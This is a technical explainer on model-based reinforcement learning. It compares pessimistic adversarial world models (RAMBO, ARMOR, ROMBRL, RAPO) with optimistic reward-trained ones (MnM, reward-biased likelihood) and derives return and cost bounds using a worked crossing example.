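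*ObsSpec* (2026) measured how quickly a fixed model goes out of date. It trains an agent that calls software tools, together with a small model that predicts the tools' outputs to reduce waiting time. It compared a model frozen after 100 policy updates with one that kept training alongside the policy. The frozen model's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower after 200 updates and 9.1 points lower after 500. These results show that the policy moved away from the frozen model's training data, but the experiment measured only prediction accuracy and speed, not how much return an agent trained inside the model would lose.

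## How does an adversarial model give a pessimistic estimate of return?

In the games described so far, the model player trains to predict well. It can instead train to make the policy look bad, as far as the data allow. The game then becomes a max–min problem:

choose π to maximise [the minimum of J(π,q) over all q in U],

where U is the uncertainty set. Each policy gets the return it would earn under the least favourable model in U. Most work on this problem concerns offline reinforcement learning.

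### Why the worst case is a lower bound

If the real dynamics p belong to U, then p is one of the models that the minimum ranges over. Hence

[minimum of J(π,q) over q in U] ≤ J(π,p).

Unlike the additive bounds, this bound needs no error term and no factor of 1/(1−γ)². It is guaranteed only if U contains p. Otherwise, the minimum can exceed the real return, and we can't detect this from the calculation.

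Whether U contains p doesn't depend on the policy, so if U contains p with probability 0.95, the bound holds for every policy at once with that probability. Unlike an unbiased estimate, the bound keeps this guarantee even for a policy that the agent picked after comparing thousands.

We return to the crossing example but ignore its cost. Nine of ten recorded crossings succeeded, so the likelihood-trained model estimates the chance of success at 0.9, while the true chance is 0.8. The set U, with radius ε, contains every success probability whose KL divergence from the fitted model is at most ε. The detour always returns 8.

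| Radius ε | Lowest chance of success in U | Worst-case return of crossing | Agent's choice | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.20 | Cross | 8.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.83 | 8.64 | Cross | 8.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 8.24 | Cross | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 6.97 | Detour | 8.0 |

The set first includes the real dynamics at a radius of about 0.037. Below that, the supposed lower bound is too high. Above about 0.072, the bound is valid but so low that the agent takes the worse route.

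Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, also bound how much the agent can lose by being pessimistic. Let π̂ be the policy that solves the max–min problem and π* any policy to compare it with. The real return of π̂ is at least its own worst-case return, which is at least the worst-case return of π*. Therefore

J(π*,p) − J(π̂,p) ≤ J(π*,p) − [minimum of J(π*,q) over q in U].

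The right-hand side depends only on π*. It has no term for the model overestimating the learned policy, which caused part of the loss in Rajeswaran and colleagues' analysis. The data need to cover only the states and actions that π* visits, a condition known as partial coverage. Earlier guarantees for fixed datasets often required data on everything any policy might do.

### RAMBO

Uehara and Sun's method requires finding the worst model in the set, but they gave no practical way to do this with neural networks. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) proposed one in *RAMBO-RL*. Their set contains the models whose squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the dataset, is small. This constraint does not restrict predictions for states and actions outside the dataset.

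RAMBO treats the model as if it were a second policy, one whose "action" is the next state and reward. The gradient of return with respect to the model's parameters is then the average, over simulated transitions, of

(r + γ·V(s') − Q(s,a)) · ∇log q(s',r|s,a).

The bracket is positive when a transition turns out better than the critic expected. Moving against this gradient makes such transitions less likely and disappointing ones more likely. To keep the model tied to the data, RAMBO minimises

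λ·J(π,q) − E_data[log q(s',r|s,a)],

which is the usual likelihood loss plus a small multiple of the policy's return.

Applying this loss to the ten crossings with λ = 0.1 lowers the model's predicted chance of success from 0.9 to 0.75. For an action with no records, the likelihood term does not constrain the prediction, so a sufficiently flexible model would predict the worst outcome it can represent. The loss therefore penalizes unfamiliar actions without a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable for neural networks. Other offline methods, such as MOPO and MOReL, use them to reduce the reward without changing the predicted transitions.

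Training starts with an ensemble of dynamics models trained by maximum likelihood. In each round, the policy acts in the current model for two or five steps at a time, starting from recorded states. The policy then trains on an equal mixture of real and simulated transitions, and the model is updated adversarially. This introduces pessimism gradually, which made the policy less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum in a one-step test problem than with COMBO, a method that penalises the value estimates directly.

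Rigter and colleagues prove the lower bound for the original set, but the algorithm no longer keeps the model within that set. It replaces the distance limit with a likelihood term and fixes λ by hand, so nobody knows which radius a given λ corresponds to. The likelihood term is also an average over records, so in the crossing example λ = 0.1 gives the same shift after ten thousand records as after ten, although the larger dataset leaves far less uncertainty. Too large a λ made training unstable and the value estimates extremely negative. On some benchmark datasets, λ = 0 worked best.

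### ARMOR

A large uncertainty set can make an agent abandon a policy that already works well. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, avoid this by measuring each policy against a reference policy π_ref, such as the controller already in use. The full version of the method, which Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) present in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, solves

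choose π to maximise [the minimum of J(π,q) − J(π_ref,q) over q in U].

Here U contains every model whose fit to the data, measured by log-likelihood and squared reward error, is within α of the best available fit. The reference policy π_ref scores zero under every model, so the best score is at least zero. If U contains the real dynamics, the chosen policy is at least as good as π_ref in reality. This guarantee still holds if α is increased further, and π_ref doesn't have to be the policy that collected the data.

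Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of five cells, where the agent starts in the middle. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1, but the data contain only moves to the left. The reference policy always goes right. An agent using ordinary worst-case reasoning goes left, because the right end is unreachable in some models consistent with the data. Under ARMOR's objective, going left scores poorly in any model where the reference policy reaches the larger reward, so the agent follows the reference policy.

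The guarantee is about improvement over the reference policy, which the designer picks, and gives no figure for return. In the crossing example with a radius of 0.2, an agent whose reference policy is to cross will keep crossing, because the detour could turn out almost 2 worse. If the reference is the detour, the agent will keep taking it, because crossing could turn out about 1 worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR cannot improve on a reference policy that is optimal for at least one model in U, however implausible that model is. For a similar reason, running the method again with its own output as the reference gains nothing.

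They also prove an absolute guarantee. With a well-chosen α, ARMOR competes with any policy that the data cover, provided that the data cover π_ref too.

In the practical algorithm, the adversary consists of a model and a critic, which together minimise three terms:

1. The critic's value for the learned policy's actions minus its value for the reference policy's actions.
2. The critic's inconsistency with the model, meaning the squared difference between each value and the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
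3. The model's error on recorded data.

The first term pushes the critic towards values that favour the reference policy. The second pushes the model towards transitions consistent with those values, and the third limits how far the model can shift. If the third term has no weight, the model can produce transitions consistent with any values, and the method reduces to imitating the reference policy.

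ARMOR uses a single model where RAMBO uses an ensemble. Its policy has a learning rate a thousand times lower than the adversary's, so that the adversary can keep up with it. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak. The same problem affects any method that searches for the worst model by gradient descent, because a search that stops early overestimates the minimum return, which makes the estimate less safe.

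### ROMBRL

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, return to absolute worst-case return and try to enforce the uncertainty set directly. Their method, ROMBRL, uses a KL ball, as in the table above. If q̄ is the maximum-likelihood model, the set contains every q for which

D(q) = E_data[KL(q̄‖q)] ≤ ε.

If this ball contains the real dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

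J(π*,p) − J(π̂,p) ≤ √C/(1−γ)² · √(4ε + c·(√(ℓ/N) + ℓ/N)).

N is the number of recorded transitions, c is a constant, and ℓ = log(2|U|/δ) grows with |U|, the number of models in the set. Neural networks form an infinite family, so a count of sufficiently different models has to replace |U|.

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all models in the class, of a model's average squared total variation error on the visits of π* to its average squared total variation error on the data. C never exceeds the largest ratio of visits, the factor in Ross and Bagnell's guarantee. If π* takes the tunnel in the delivery-robot example and the data contain no tunnel trips, a model could fit every record and still be wrong about the tunnel, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. C can be smaller than the largest ratio of visits, for example when every model in the class gives the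 road and the tunnel the same chance of being open, because data about one are then also data about the other.

The proof follows Uehara and Sun's argument, but Chen and colleagues state that two lemmas in the earlier analysis of a similar, likelihood-based set are wrong.

### Three update rules

To solve the max–min problem, Chen and colleagues write the model's objective as

L = J(π,q) + λ·(D(q) − ε),

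where λ now multiplies the constraint instead of the return. They compare three ways of updating the players.

The simplest approach is to alternate updates between the policy and the model. The policy follows the gradient of J, the model moves against the gradient of L, and λ stays fixed. Each treats the other as part of its environment, as in RAMBO.

Unconstrained Stackelberg updates keep λ fixed but make the policy the leader. The policy's gradient gains the implicit term from the previous section.

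Constrained Stackelberg updates also learn the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η_λ·(D(q) − ε)).

ROMBRL raises the multiplier while the model is outside the ball and lowers it while the model is inside. The policy's implicit term then accounts for the responses of both the model and the multiplier.

A fixed multiplier and a fixed radius can produce different behaviour. With RAMBO's loss and the multiplier fixed at λ = 0.1, the chance of a successful crossing under the model is 0.75 if the policy always crosses, but 0.85 if it crosses half the time. With the radius of the ball fixed at 0.05, the chance under the worst model is 0.78 in both cases. A leader that anticipates how the model responds under the fixed multiplier therefore has a reason to cross less often, and that reason comes only from the form of the penalty.

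The third rule's implicit term is zero when the model is exactly the worst one in the ball. No small move within the ball can then lower the return any further to first order, so the model's response to a small change in policy makes no first-order difference. Substituting the optimality conditions into Chen and colleagues' formula confirms this. The plain gradient of J is already correct at that point, and the extra term can matter only while the model has not reached its best response to the policy. The term may well be useful then, since the third rule did clearly best on the one task where Chen and colleagues compared all three.

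### Learning rates and second-order terms

For convergence, the model must learn much faster than the multiplier, and the multiplier much faster than the policy, because each update relies on the faster ones having finished. The multiplier's update depends on whether the worst model lies outside the ball, so the model must be near its minimum for the current λ. The policy's gradient relies on the model and multiplier having settled for the current policy. Even with these learning speeds, the theory guarantees convergence only from a starting point near an equilibrium. On a hopping task, performance was high with a model learning rate of 0.01 and a policy learning rate of 0.0001, and collapsed when both were 0.01.

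The implicit term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which has ten billion entries for a model with 100,000 parameters. Unlike Nikishin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues keep the inverse but make two approximations.

First, Chen and colleagues replace the second derivatives of log q with products of first derivatives, which take much less computation. When the data come from the model itself, the two are equal on average, except for their sign. Here the match is only approximate, because the formula also weights each transition by the return that follows it. They argue that the error is negligible when rewards are rare. But they derive this by treating the later return as independent of the state that the transition leads to. This is not true in general, so the error can be larger than they state.

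Second, they estimate the matrix from a small sample of trajectories and transitions. The estimate is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a few low-rank matrices. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting such sums, requires inverting only matrices as large as the sample. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A training epoch took about 13% longer than RAMBO's.

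Old simulated data also becomes misleading as the model changes. ROMBRL reuses each batch for several updates but ignores transitions whose probability under the model or policy has shifted too far, much as PPO does for policies.

### How large should the set be?

The radius must be large enough for the set to contain the real dynamics, but any further increase makes the agent more cautious. For finite problems, Chen and colleagues derive a sufficient radius from the data. At 95% confidence, the radius for one state–action pair with three possible outcomes is about 0.016 with 1,000 records and 0.0019 with 10,000.

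Their corresponding theorem for continuous states assumes that the number of records at every recorded state and action grows without limit. Robot data rarely contain exactly the same state twice, so the theorem gives little guidance in practice. The experiments used a radius ε of 10 throughout. For a Gaussian prediction of fixed width, a KL divergence of 10 corresponds to moving the mean by about 4.5 standard deviations. This may be a small physical distance in a nearly deterministic simulator, but it makes the theorem's bound too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and perfect coverage, the bound allows a loss of more than 63,000, when the highest possible return is 100. Bringing the bound below 100 would require an ε under 0.000025.

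Part of the difficulty is that "uncertainty" can mean either doubt about one fixed environment, which should shrink as data accumulate, or the range of conditions a policy may meet after training, which more data don't reduce. ROMBRL's theorems concern the first, but its tests add noise to the environment after training, so they measure the second. As the noise increased, a radius of 1 became too small, and radii of 20 or 50 restored performance.

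*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) addresses only the second meaning. Their method, RAPO, trains a policy in a simulator and lets the next-state distribution at each state and action vary within a KL ball around the simulator's distribution. They argue that earlier adversarial methods, which search over a limited family of disturbed environments, can miss the worst case or become over-cautious by relying on extreme environments.

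RAPO avoids the search by using an equivalent problem with a single unknown, η. For a next-state value V, simulator dynamics p̂ and radius ε, the worst expected value in the ball is the maximum over η > 0 of

−(1/η)·log E_p̂[exp(−η·V)] − ε/η.

Multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(−η·V) and rescaling gives the corresponding worst distribution. If the simulator gives a crossing a 0.9 chance of success, η = 0.1 lowers this to 0.80 and the expected return to 8.41, at a KL divergence of 0.043. Assuming the worst of ten equally likely sampled outcomes would be much harsher, with a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3.

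Another advantage of the formula is that every positive η gives a value at or below the true worst case. A poor choice of η therefore makes the estimate too cautious, whereas a poor search for the worst model makes it too optimistic. Estimating the average from a few samples does bring back some optimism. A neural network predicts η for each state, and a second mechanism gives more weight to simulators in which the policy does badly, for instance because the robot is heavier. Kim and Sreenath prove that the gap between ordinary and worst-case value grows at most in proportion to √ε. The designer can therefore use ε to control the trade-off between performance and robustness, but still has to choose its value.

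The shape of the set of models matters as well as its size. RAPO's ball applies separately to every state and action, so the worst case has the worst allowed transition at every step. ROMBRL limits only the average divergence over the data, so the worst model can have most of its error in a few decisive transitions. Chen and colleagues attribute RAMBO's over-conservatism to its alternating updates, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ROMBRL also optimises for the worst model in a set.

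### Fixed datasets and exploration

Pessimism makes the model less likely to overrate actions but more likely to underrate them. Offline, overrating is the more harmful error because the policy will choose the overrated action, and no new data will arrive to correct the mistake before deployment. If the model underrates an action, the agent loses only the difference between that action and a familiar one. Chen and colleagues also warn that an offline model trained to raise return can drift away from the real dynamics and mislead the policy.

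When the agent can collect data, the argument for pessimism reverses. A pessimistic model underrates whatever the agent has not tried, and these errors last because the agent avoids the routes that would correct them. In the delivery-robot example, suppose the data are consistent with an average reward anywhere between 2 and 9 for the tunnel, while the road always gives 5. With a pessimistic model, the robot takes the road and learns nothing more about the tunnel. The exploration methods in the previous section therefore add a bonus for return to the model's likelihood, whereas RAMBO subtracts one.

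Offline, a cautious robot that must commit to one route could minimise its largest possible regret instead of maximising its worst-case return. Regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best choice. The road's largest regret is 4, if the tunnel's average is 9, and the tunnel's is 3, if its average is 2, so this robot takes the tunnel. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the two goals coincide online, where exploration can eventually show which route is better. With a fixed dataset they can differ permanently, and the designer has to choose between them.

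## Does a model trained on the policy's objective learn to flatter the policy?

RAMBO and ROMBRL train the dynamics model to lower the policy's return, while MnM trains it to raise a bound on that return. One might therefore expect MnM's model to predict outcomes that favor the policy. This worry combines two claims, that a shared objective makes the model optimistic and that the optimism misleads the policy.

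MnM's model is optimistic wherever outcomes are random, because the model that maximises the tightened bound multiplies the real probability of each trajectory by its return. If the dynamics are deterministic, there are no alternative outcomes to reweight, so the best model matches the real dynamics exactly.

To keep the optimism from misleading the policy, the policy's objective has to include the log-ratio penalty at full weight, and the classifier has to estimate that penalty well. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the optimistic model overestimates real return under the original reward, which lacks the penalty.

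### The same model with and without the penalty

In the crossing example, the return-weighted model predicts a return of 9.62 and a cost of 0.048, while the true averages are 8.4 and 0.2. If the detour returns 8, overestimating the return from crossing does not reduce what the agent earns, because crossing still earns more on average.

If the detour's return is raised to 9, the detour is better than crossing by 0.6 on average, and it has no cost. An agent that maximises return in the optimistic model still makes the mistake of crossing, because the model predicts a return of 9.62 for it. With the same model, an agent that maximises the full bound takes the detour, because the penalty lowers the value of crossing to 8.4.

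More data would not correct this mistake. In ordinary model exploitation, the policy relies on an error caused by too little data or capacity, and recording some real failures can remove that error. Here the model overestimates the chance of success even after a million recorded crossings, because its objective favours doing so. An agent that ignored the penalty would cross indefinitely, losing 0.6 each time and running at twice the cost budget.

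### A weaker penalty

An algorithm can also keep the penalty but give it too little weight. Suppose a coefficient c multiplies the penalty, so that the objective is

E_q[log R(τ) + c·(log p(τ) − log q(τ))].

Dividing by c gives the original objective with R^(1/c) in place of R. The best model is therefore

q(τ) ∝ p(τ)·R(τ)^(1/c),

and the exponential of the objective's maximum is (E_p[R^(1/c)])^c. For the crossing, where the true chance of failure is 0.2 and the true return is 8.4, this gives the following values.

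| Coefficient c | Chance of failure in the model | Return in the model | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 9.20 | 7.91 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 9.62 | 8.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 9.92 | 8.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 10.00 | 9.78 |

With c = 1, the value equals the true return. With any smaller c, it exceeds the true return whenever returns vary, so the objective is no longer a lower bound. With c above 1, the bound still holds but is looser. At c = 0.5, the agent barely prefers the detour, which returns 9. At c = 0.1, the model assigns almost no probability to failure, and the agent crosses. The example is illustrative and does not describe any published system's setting.

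A poorly calibrated classifier can weaken the penalty in the same way. Log-odds that are always half the correct size have the same effect as setting c to 0.5. Even a small error can matter. If a model never predicts failure, every crossing it simulates is a success, and each one looks realistic on its own. The only sign of the missing failures is that successes are a little too common, so the ideal classifier outputs 0.44 for a success, only slightly below the 0.5 at which the penalty disappears.

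### Optimism in MnM's robot tasks

Eysenbach and colleagues found optimistic predictions in two simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm has to move a puck, and the learned model predicted that the puck would start sliding towards the arm before the arm touched it. In the other, a two-legged "cheetah" learns to run, and the model overestimated its chance of staying upright after tripping. They suggest that both errors may help the agent learn, because in the model's predictions the agent reaches the puck more easily and recovers from more stumbles.

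The dynamics in both tasks are deterministic, so an ideal version of MnM would have learned them exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a neural network of limited capacity can't represent the dynamics exactly, so they are effectively random for the network. The objective can then favour the better of the outcomes that the network can't distinguish. The exact penalty for predicting that a puck moves by itself would be infinite, but the classifier's estimate was finite, and the model still made that prediction.

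For these tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues used MnM-approx, the variant that keeps the classifier term in the model's loss but drops the penalty from the policy's reward. In the crossing example, this combination makes the agent cross when it should take the detour, so one might expect MnM-approx to badly overestimate how well its policies perform.

The evidence suggests that a model trained on the policy's objective does not learn to overstate the policy's return. Eysenbach and colleagues compared Q-values, which estimate long-run return, during training on a task where a robot arm opens a drawer. MnM-approx's Q-values were more accurate and more stable than those of MBPO, which uses a likelihood-trained model. MBPO's Q-values became very large. The researchers suggest that MBPO's policy may be exploiting errors in its model and that MnM-approx seems to avoid this.

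That interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't show that optimism is harmless. The drawer task was chosen because the two methods performed noticeably differently on it. The two models also differ in more than their optimism. MnM-approx's loss includes the value term V(s'), which makes its model optimistic, but the model also trains against a classifier, which may make its transitions more realistic. That benefit could outweigh the harm from the value term. Testing this would require a version with the classifier but without V(s').

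Some features of the experiments also limit the harm from an optimistic model. The tasks are nearly deterministic, so there are few plausible outcomes for the model to predict. The classifier term in the model's loss still discourages unrealistic predictions, and the agent keeps collecting real data. On one control task, performance fell roughly linearly as the simulated trajectories got longer.

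Eysenbach and colleagues call the penalty a double-edged sword. Many exploration methods reward the agent for visiting places where its model is wrong, so that it can learn about them, but the penalty discourages those visits. It therefore keeps the policy from relying on an optimistic model but also discourages it from collecting the data that would test the model.

### Optimism as a method of exploration

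Work on adaptive control treats optimism in the model as desirable, because it offsets the tendency of likelihood-trained models to underrate untried actions. Kumar and Becker proposed the method, reward-biased maximum likelihood, in 1982. After t observations, it chooses the model q that maximises

α(t)·[maximum of J(π,q) over π] + (1/t)·[sum of log q(s'|s,a) over the data].

The agent then follows the best policy for that model. *Optimistic World Models* relates this approach to upper-confidence-bound methods, which search an uncertainty set for the model with the highest return. Reward-biased likelihood trades off return against fit to the data instead of restricting the search to a set.

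The weight α(t) has to shrink to zero, or the bias remains however much data the agent collects. In the crossing example, suppose the detour returns 9, α stays at 0.5, and 80% of a very large number of recorded crossings succeeded. The model then estimates the chance of success at 0.959 and predicts a return of 9.67, so the agent keeps crossing. If α instead keeps falling towards zero, the estimate moves back towards 0.8 and the agent switches to the detour.

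But α(t) must not shrink too quickly. If the objective is multiplied by t, each recorded transition has a weight of 1 and the return has a weight of t·α(t). Suppose the agent gave up on an action after ten unlucky attempts. The weight of those ten records stays fixed, so if t·α(t) grows without limit, the bonus eventually outweighs them and the agent tries the action again. With α(t) = 1/√t, for example, α has fallen to 0.01 after 10,000 observations, while t·α(t) has risen to 100. For finite problems, the model's estimates and the agent's policy then converge, on average over time, to the real dynamics and an optimal policy.

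Reward-biased likelihood trains the policy on the optimistic model without correcting for the optimism, but makes the optimism fade over time, while MnM keeps the optimism permanently and corrects for it in the policy's reward. MnM-approx neither decays its model's preference for high-value states nor corrects for it in the policy's reward.

*Optimistic World Models* applies the older idea to DreamerV3 and to STORM, an agent whose world model is a transformer. It adds a loss that weights the log-probability of each imagined transition by how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic's estimate. RAMBO uses nearly the same gradient with the opposite sign. An entropy term keeps the model's predictions from concentrating on a few favourable outcomes. The rest of the agent stays the same, and DreamerV3 takes about 20% longer to train.

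The main experiments hold α constant at 0.0001 instead of decaying it, which leaves a small permanent bias. The paper acknowledges that a constant α, or even one proportional to 1/√t, may be too simple. Larger values can hurt performance. With α = 0.1, the agent did poorly on a task where it has to swing up a pole and gets a reward only near the goal. The convergence theorem would not cover these neural-network agents even with a decaying α.

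The main result is on Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 video games with about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the mean score rose from 97% for DreamerV3 to 153% for its optimistic version. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points gained. In Krull, the mean score rose from 8,320 to 16,816 but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs produced the gain. The gain in Up N Down is more convincing because the median rose from 14,185 to 51,325. Across all 26 games, the optimistic agent had the higher mean score in 14 and the original in 11, and both scored zero in the remaining game.

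The results fit the theory better on tasks with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. With 40 million samples, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 on Private Eye, a game with widely spaced rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, another such game, it reached the same score with fewer samples. It also did better on two swing-up tasks with sparse rewards, but the two agents performed similarly on most other control tasks. The optimistic version of STORM averaged 81%, and the original averaged 76%. Mild optimism thus seems to help when an agent must search for reward, and makes little consistent difference elsewhere.

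### When no new data arrive

Exploration justifies optimism only if the agent can act on its optimistic predictions and observe the results. Suppose the delivery robot has a fixed dataset of trips by road, which always give a reward of 5, and has never seen the tunnel. Any bonus for return makes the model predict that the tunnel is always open, because no data contradict that prediction. An agent trained offline would be deployed with this error. If the tunnel were open on only 30% of days, the robot would earn an average of 3 per trip instead of the 5 it could earn by road.

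This is why Chen and colleagues warn against return-driven model updates offline. They cite a comparison of published results in which a method with such updates did worse than one that left its model unchanged. The two methods come from separate papers and probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the updates, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Keeping MnM's penalty would help only partly, because the classifier can't estimate it in the tunnel without real tunnel trips to learn from. Penalties for model error are valuable where the data provide some guidance. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier offline methods needed such terms to perform well. A penalty can therefore be essential offline even if it is a hindrance online.

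### World models that train alongside the policy

Several systems from 2026 update a large world model as the policy improves but do not train the model on return. The updates help keep the model accurate as the policy reaches new situations.

*WoVR* and *Rollback* use video models as simulators to train robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language agents that call software tools or carry out household tasks, science experiments and online shopping in text. Its world model is a language model that predicts what the agent will observe after an action.

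| System | What the world model trains to do | Real data | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WoVR* | Predict real video | 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 77.5% task success | 82.5% |
| *Rollback* | Predict real camera views and joint positions, followed by distillation for speed | Successes and failures of recent policies, added to earlier data | 64.7%, 26.7% and 52.6% success on three tasks | 69.3%, 40.0% and 64.4% |
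| Liu and colleagues | Predict the real next observation, with extra guidance from a teacher | Transitions from the current policy | Prediction score 26.9% and 29.1% lower for two model sizes | Full prediction score |

The *WoVR* ablation is the best controlled of these. It uses two suites of simulated manipulation tasks, and both versions in the table have 2,500 real trajectories. In the version without updates, all of them come from the starting policy. Success was 75.8% with only the first 1,500 trajectories. Adding 1,000 more from the same policy raised it by 1.7 percentage points, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it by 6.7, so the source of the added data mattered more than the amount.

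Before the update, the policy's success rate in the world model kept rising while its success rate in the test environment lagged. After the update, the two rates were closer. A policy can benefit from a model's favourable errors even when the model is trained only to predict. In one example, the model showed the robot grasping an object successfully when the real grasp failed, and a reward classifier given only the generated video would count this as a success.

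*WoVR* also reduces such errors by starting some simulated trajectories close to the point where the policy usually fails. The model then has fewer steps in which to make errors before reaching that point. Without these starting points, average success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. MBPO applies the same principle by running short trajectories from recorded states.

*Rollback* relies on its world model even more directly. It returns the simulation to an earlier decision, tries alternative actions, and labels each action by the share of its simulated continuations that succeed. A separate reward model judges success from those continuations, so an error in the world model can produce a false label.

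Training with a frozen model barely improved the policy at ball tossing or tabletop curling, while training with an updated model helped more. In ball tossing, the policy succeeded in 23 of 90 throws before training, 24 with the frozen model and 36 with the updated one. In curling, it won 69 of 135 games before training, 71 with the frozen model and 87 with the updated one. The difference on the third task, pulling blocks out of a tower, was only seven successes in 150 trials and could easily be chance.

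*Rollback* also measures how closely its models follow reality by replaying recorded actions from 64 curling episodes. The average pixel error was 19.5 for the frozen model and 13.0 for the updated one, but this difference overstates the benefit of updating because the updated model had trained on those same episodes. In another test, the reward model correctly detected no successes in 40 simulated replays of failed attempts to pull out a block. That is reassuring about ordinary failures, but it does not test exploitation, because the replays use actions recorded on the real robot, whereas the search during training favours actions that appear to succeed in the model.

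The language-agent system uses two filters to protect against misleading predictions. At each step, the agent drafts an action, the world model predicts its result, and the agent decides whether to revise the draft. During training, the first filter replaces unreliable predictions with the actual observation, and it accepts more predictions as the world model improves. The second filter chooses between the revised action and the draft.

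The world model's loss has two parts, and neither rewards the model for predicting success. The first is ordinary likelihood on real transitions. The second uses a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that is given the real next observation and estimates how probable each word of the model's own prediction should have been.

Liu and colleagues' ablation with a frozen model measures how well the model predicts the facts that an action changes, but not how much task success the agent loses. In a separate ablation, removing the predictions lowered task success by 9.8% with the smaller language model and 24.1% with the larger one, which shows that the agent uses them. Less accurate predictions would probably lower success too, but neither ablation measures by how much.

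### How biased rewards limit what training can guarantee

Training the model only to predict does not remove every bias, and Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) analyse what the remaining bias does to the policy. Their method, WMRL, trains language models to carry out data-science and machine-learning research. Running each proposed experiment is slow, so a world model reads the agent's code and predicts the score it would get. They write the predicted score of a trajectory as

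predicted score = real score + bias + noise,

where B is the largest size of the bias and σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise. If J* is the best achievable expected score and J_T is the expected score after T updates, their theorem states that

J* − J_T ≤ (a term that shrinks as T grows) + O(B²) + O(σ²).

Smaller update steps reduce the noise term, but neither they nor longer training reduces the bias term, so bias limits the score that the theorem can guarantee. The theorem also assumes that any policy whose gradient is close to zero is close to optimal, which rules out poor local optima.

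The result is an upper bound on the loss, so an agent trained on a biased model may still reach the best score. If the model overrated every solution by the same amount, the bias would have no effect, because WMRL compares each score with the average of its group. Bias does harm when it favours some choices over others. In the crossing example, the optimistic model overrates crossing by 1.22 but doesn't overrate the detour. With the detour at 9, an agent that trains on these predictions loses 0.6 per decision, however long it trains.

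WMRL corrects predicted scores by running about 10% of the groups of solutions for real and fitting an increasing function that converts predicted scores into real ones. It refits this function as new results arrive, and gives the real results more weight when the corrected predictions are inaccurate. The theory shows that these corrections improve the guarantee.

A function that never decreases can correct exaggerated scores, but it can't reverse a wrong ranking. Suppose the real runs include equal numbers of crossings and detours. The model predicts 9.62 for crossing and 9 for the detour, while the real averages are 8.4 and 9. The best-fitting function of this kind gives both choices a score of 8.7, so the corrected predictions favour neither. Only the real runs, which also contribute directly to the policy's gradient, show that the detour is better.

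## Can one model bound return from below and cost from above?

To certify a policy, an agent needs a lower bound on its real return and an upper bound on its real cost. Additive bounds give both with a single model, by subtracting an allowance for model error from the predicted return and adding one to the predicted cost. Safe agents use such allowances as penalties or confidence bounds, and the exact model is best for both return and cost. Using one model is harder with variational and worst-case bounds, because their best models differ from the real dynamics by design, and a difference that suits the return bound may not suit the cost bound.

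### The variational bound applied to cost

MnM's bound concerns the logarithm of an expected positive quantity, and nothing in the derivation requires that quantity to be a return. Putting the cost C(τ) of a trajectory in its place gives

log E_p[C(τ)] ≥ E_q[log C(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)].

The inequality is correct, but it bounds cost from below, so it can prove that a policy exceeds its budget but not that it stays within it. For the crossing, the bound is tightest when every crossing fails in the model. It is then exactly 0.2, which shows that crossing exceeds the budget of 0.1. If the model gives success any probability, the average includes the logarithm of zero and the bound falls to zero, which is uninformative because no policy has a negative cost.

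Training a policy to minimise this quantity would be counterproductive. The log-ratio penalty lowers the estimate wherever the model is wrong. A lower estimate is conservative for return, but for cost it makes a policy look safer where the model is least accurate.

### Bounding the margin below a maximum cost

A small change reverses the direction. Suppose that every trajectory costs less than some number M. Then M − C(τ) is positive, and the agent wants it to be large, just as it wants return to be large. Jensen's inequality gives

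log E_p[M − C(τ)] ≥ L_M(π,q) = E_q[log(M − C(τ)) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)],

and rearranging gives

E_p[C(τ)] ≤ M − exp(L_M(π,q)).

This is an upper bound on cost for every policy and model. It comes from a short derivation, not a published method tested in experiments.

The model that makes the cost bound tight is proportional to p(τ)·(M − C(τ)), so it makes costly trajectories rarer than they really are. For the crossing with M = 2, M − C(τ) is 2 for a success and 1 for a failure, so this model raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.889. The bound then equals the true expected cost, 0.2. The model that is best for the return bound raises the chance of success to 0.952.

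| Chance of failure in the model (also its predicted cost) | Upper bound on real cost | Lower bound on real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 3.58 |
| 0.2 (the real value) | 0.259 | 7.25 |
| 0.111 (best for cost) | 0.200 | 8.13 |
| 0.048 (best for return) | 0.245 | 8.40 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 8.00 |

The real cost is 0.2 and the real return is 8.4, so both bounds are valid in every row, but they are never both tight. This doesn't affect the decision at a budget of 0.1, where the agent correctly refuses to cross under either optimal model. At a budget of 0.22, crossing would be allowed, and the agent could confirm this with the cost-optimal model but not with the return-optimal one.

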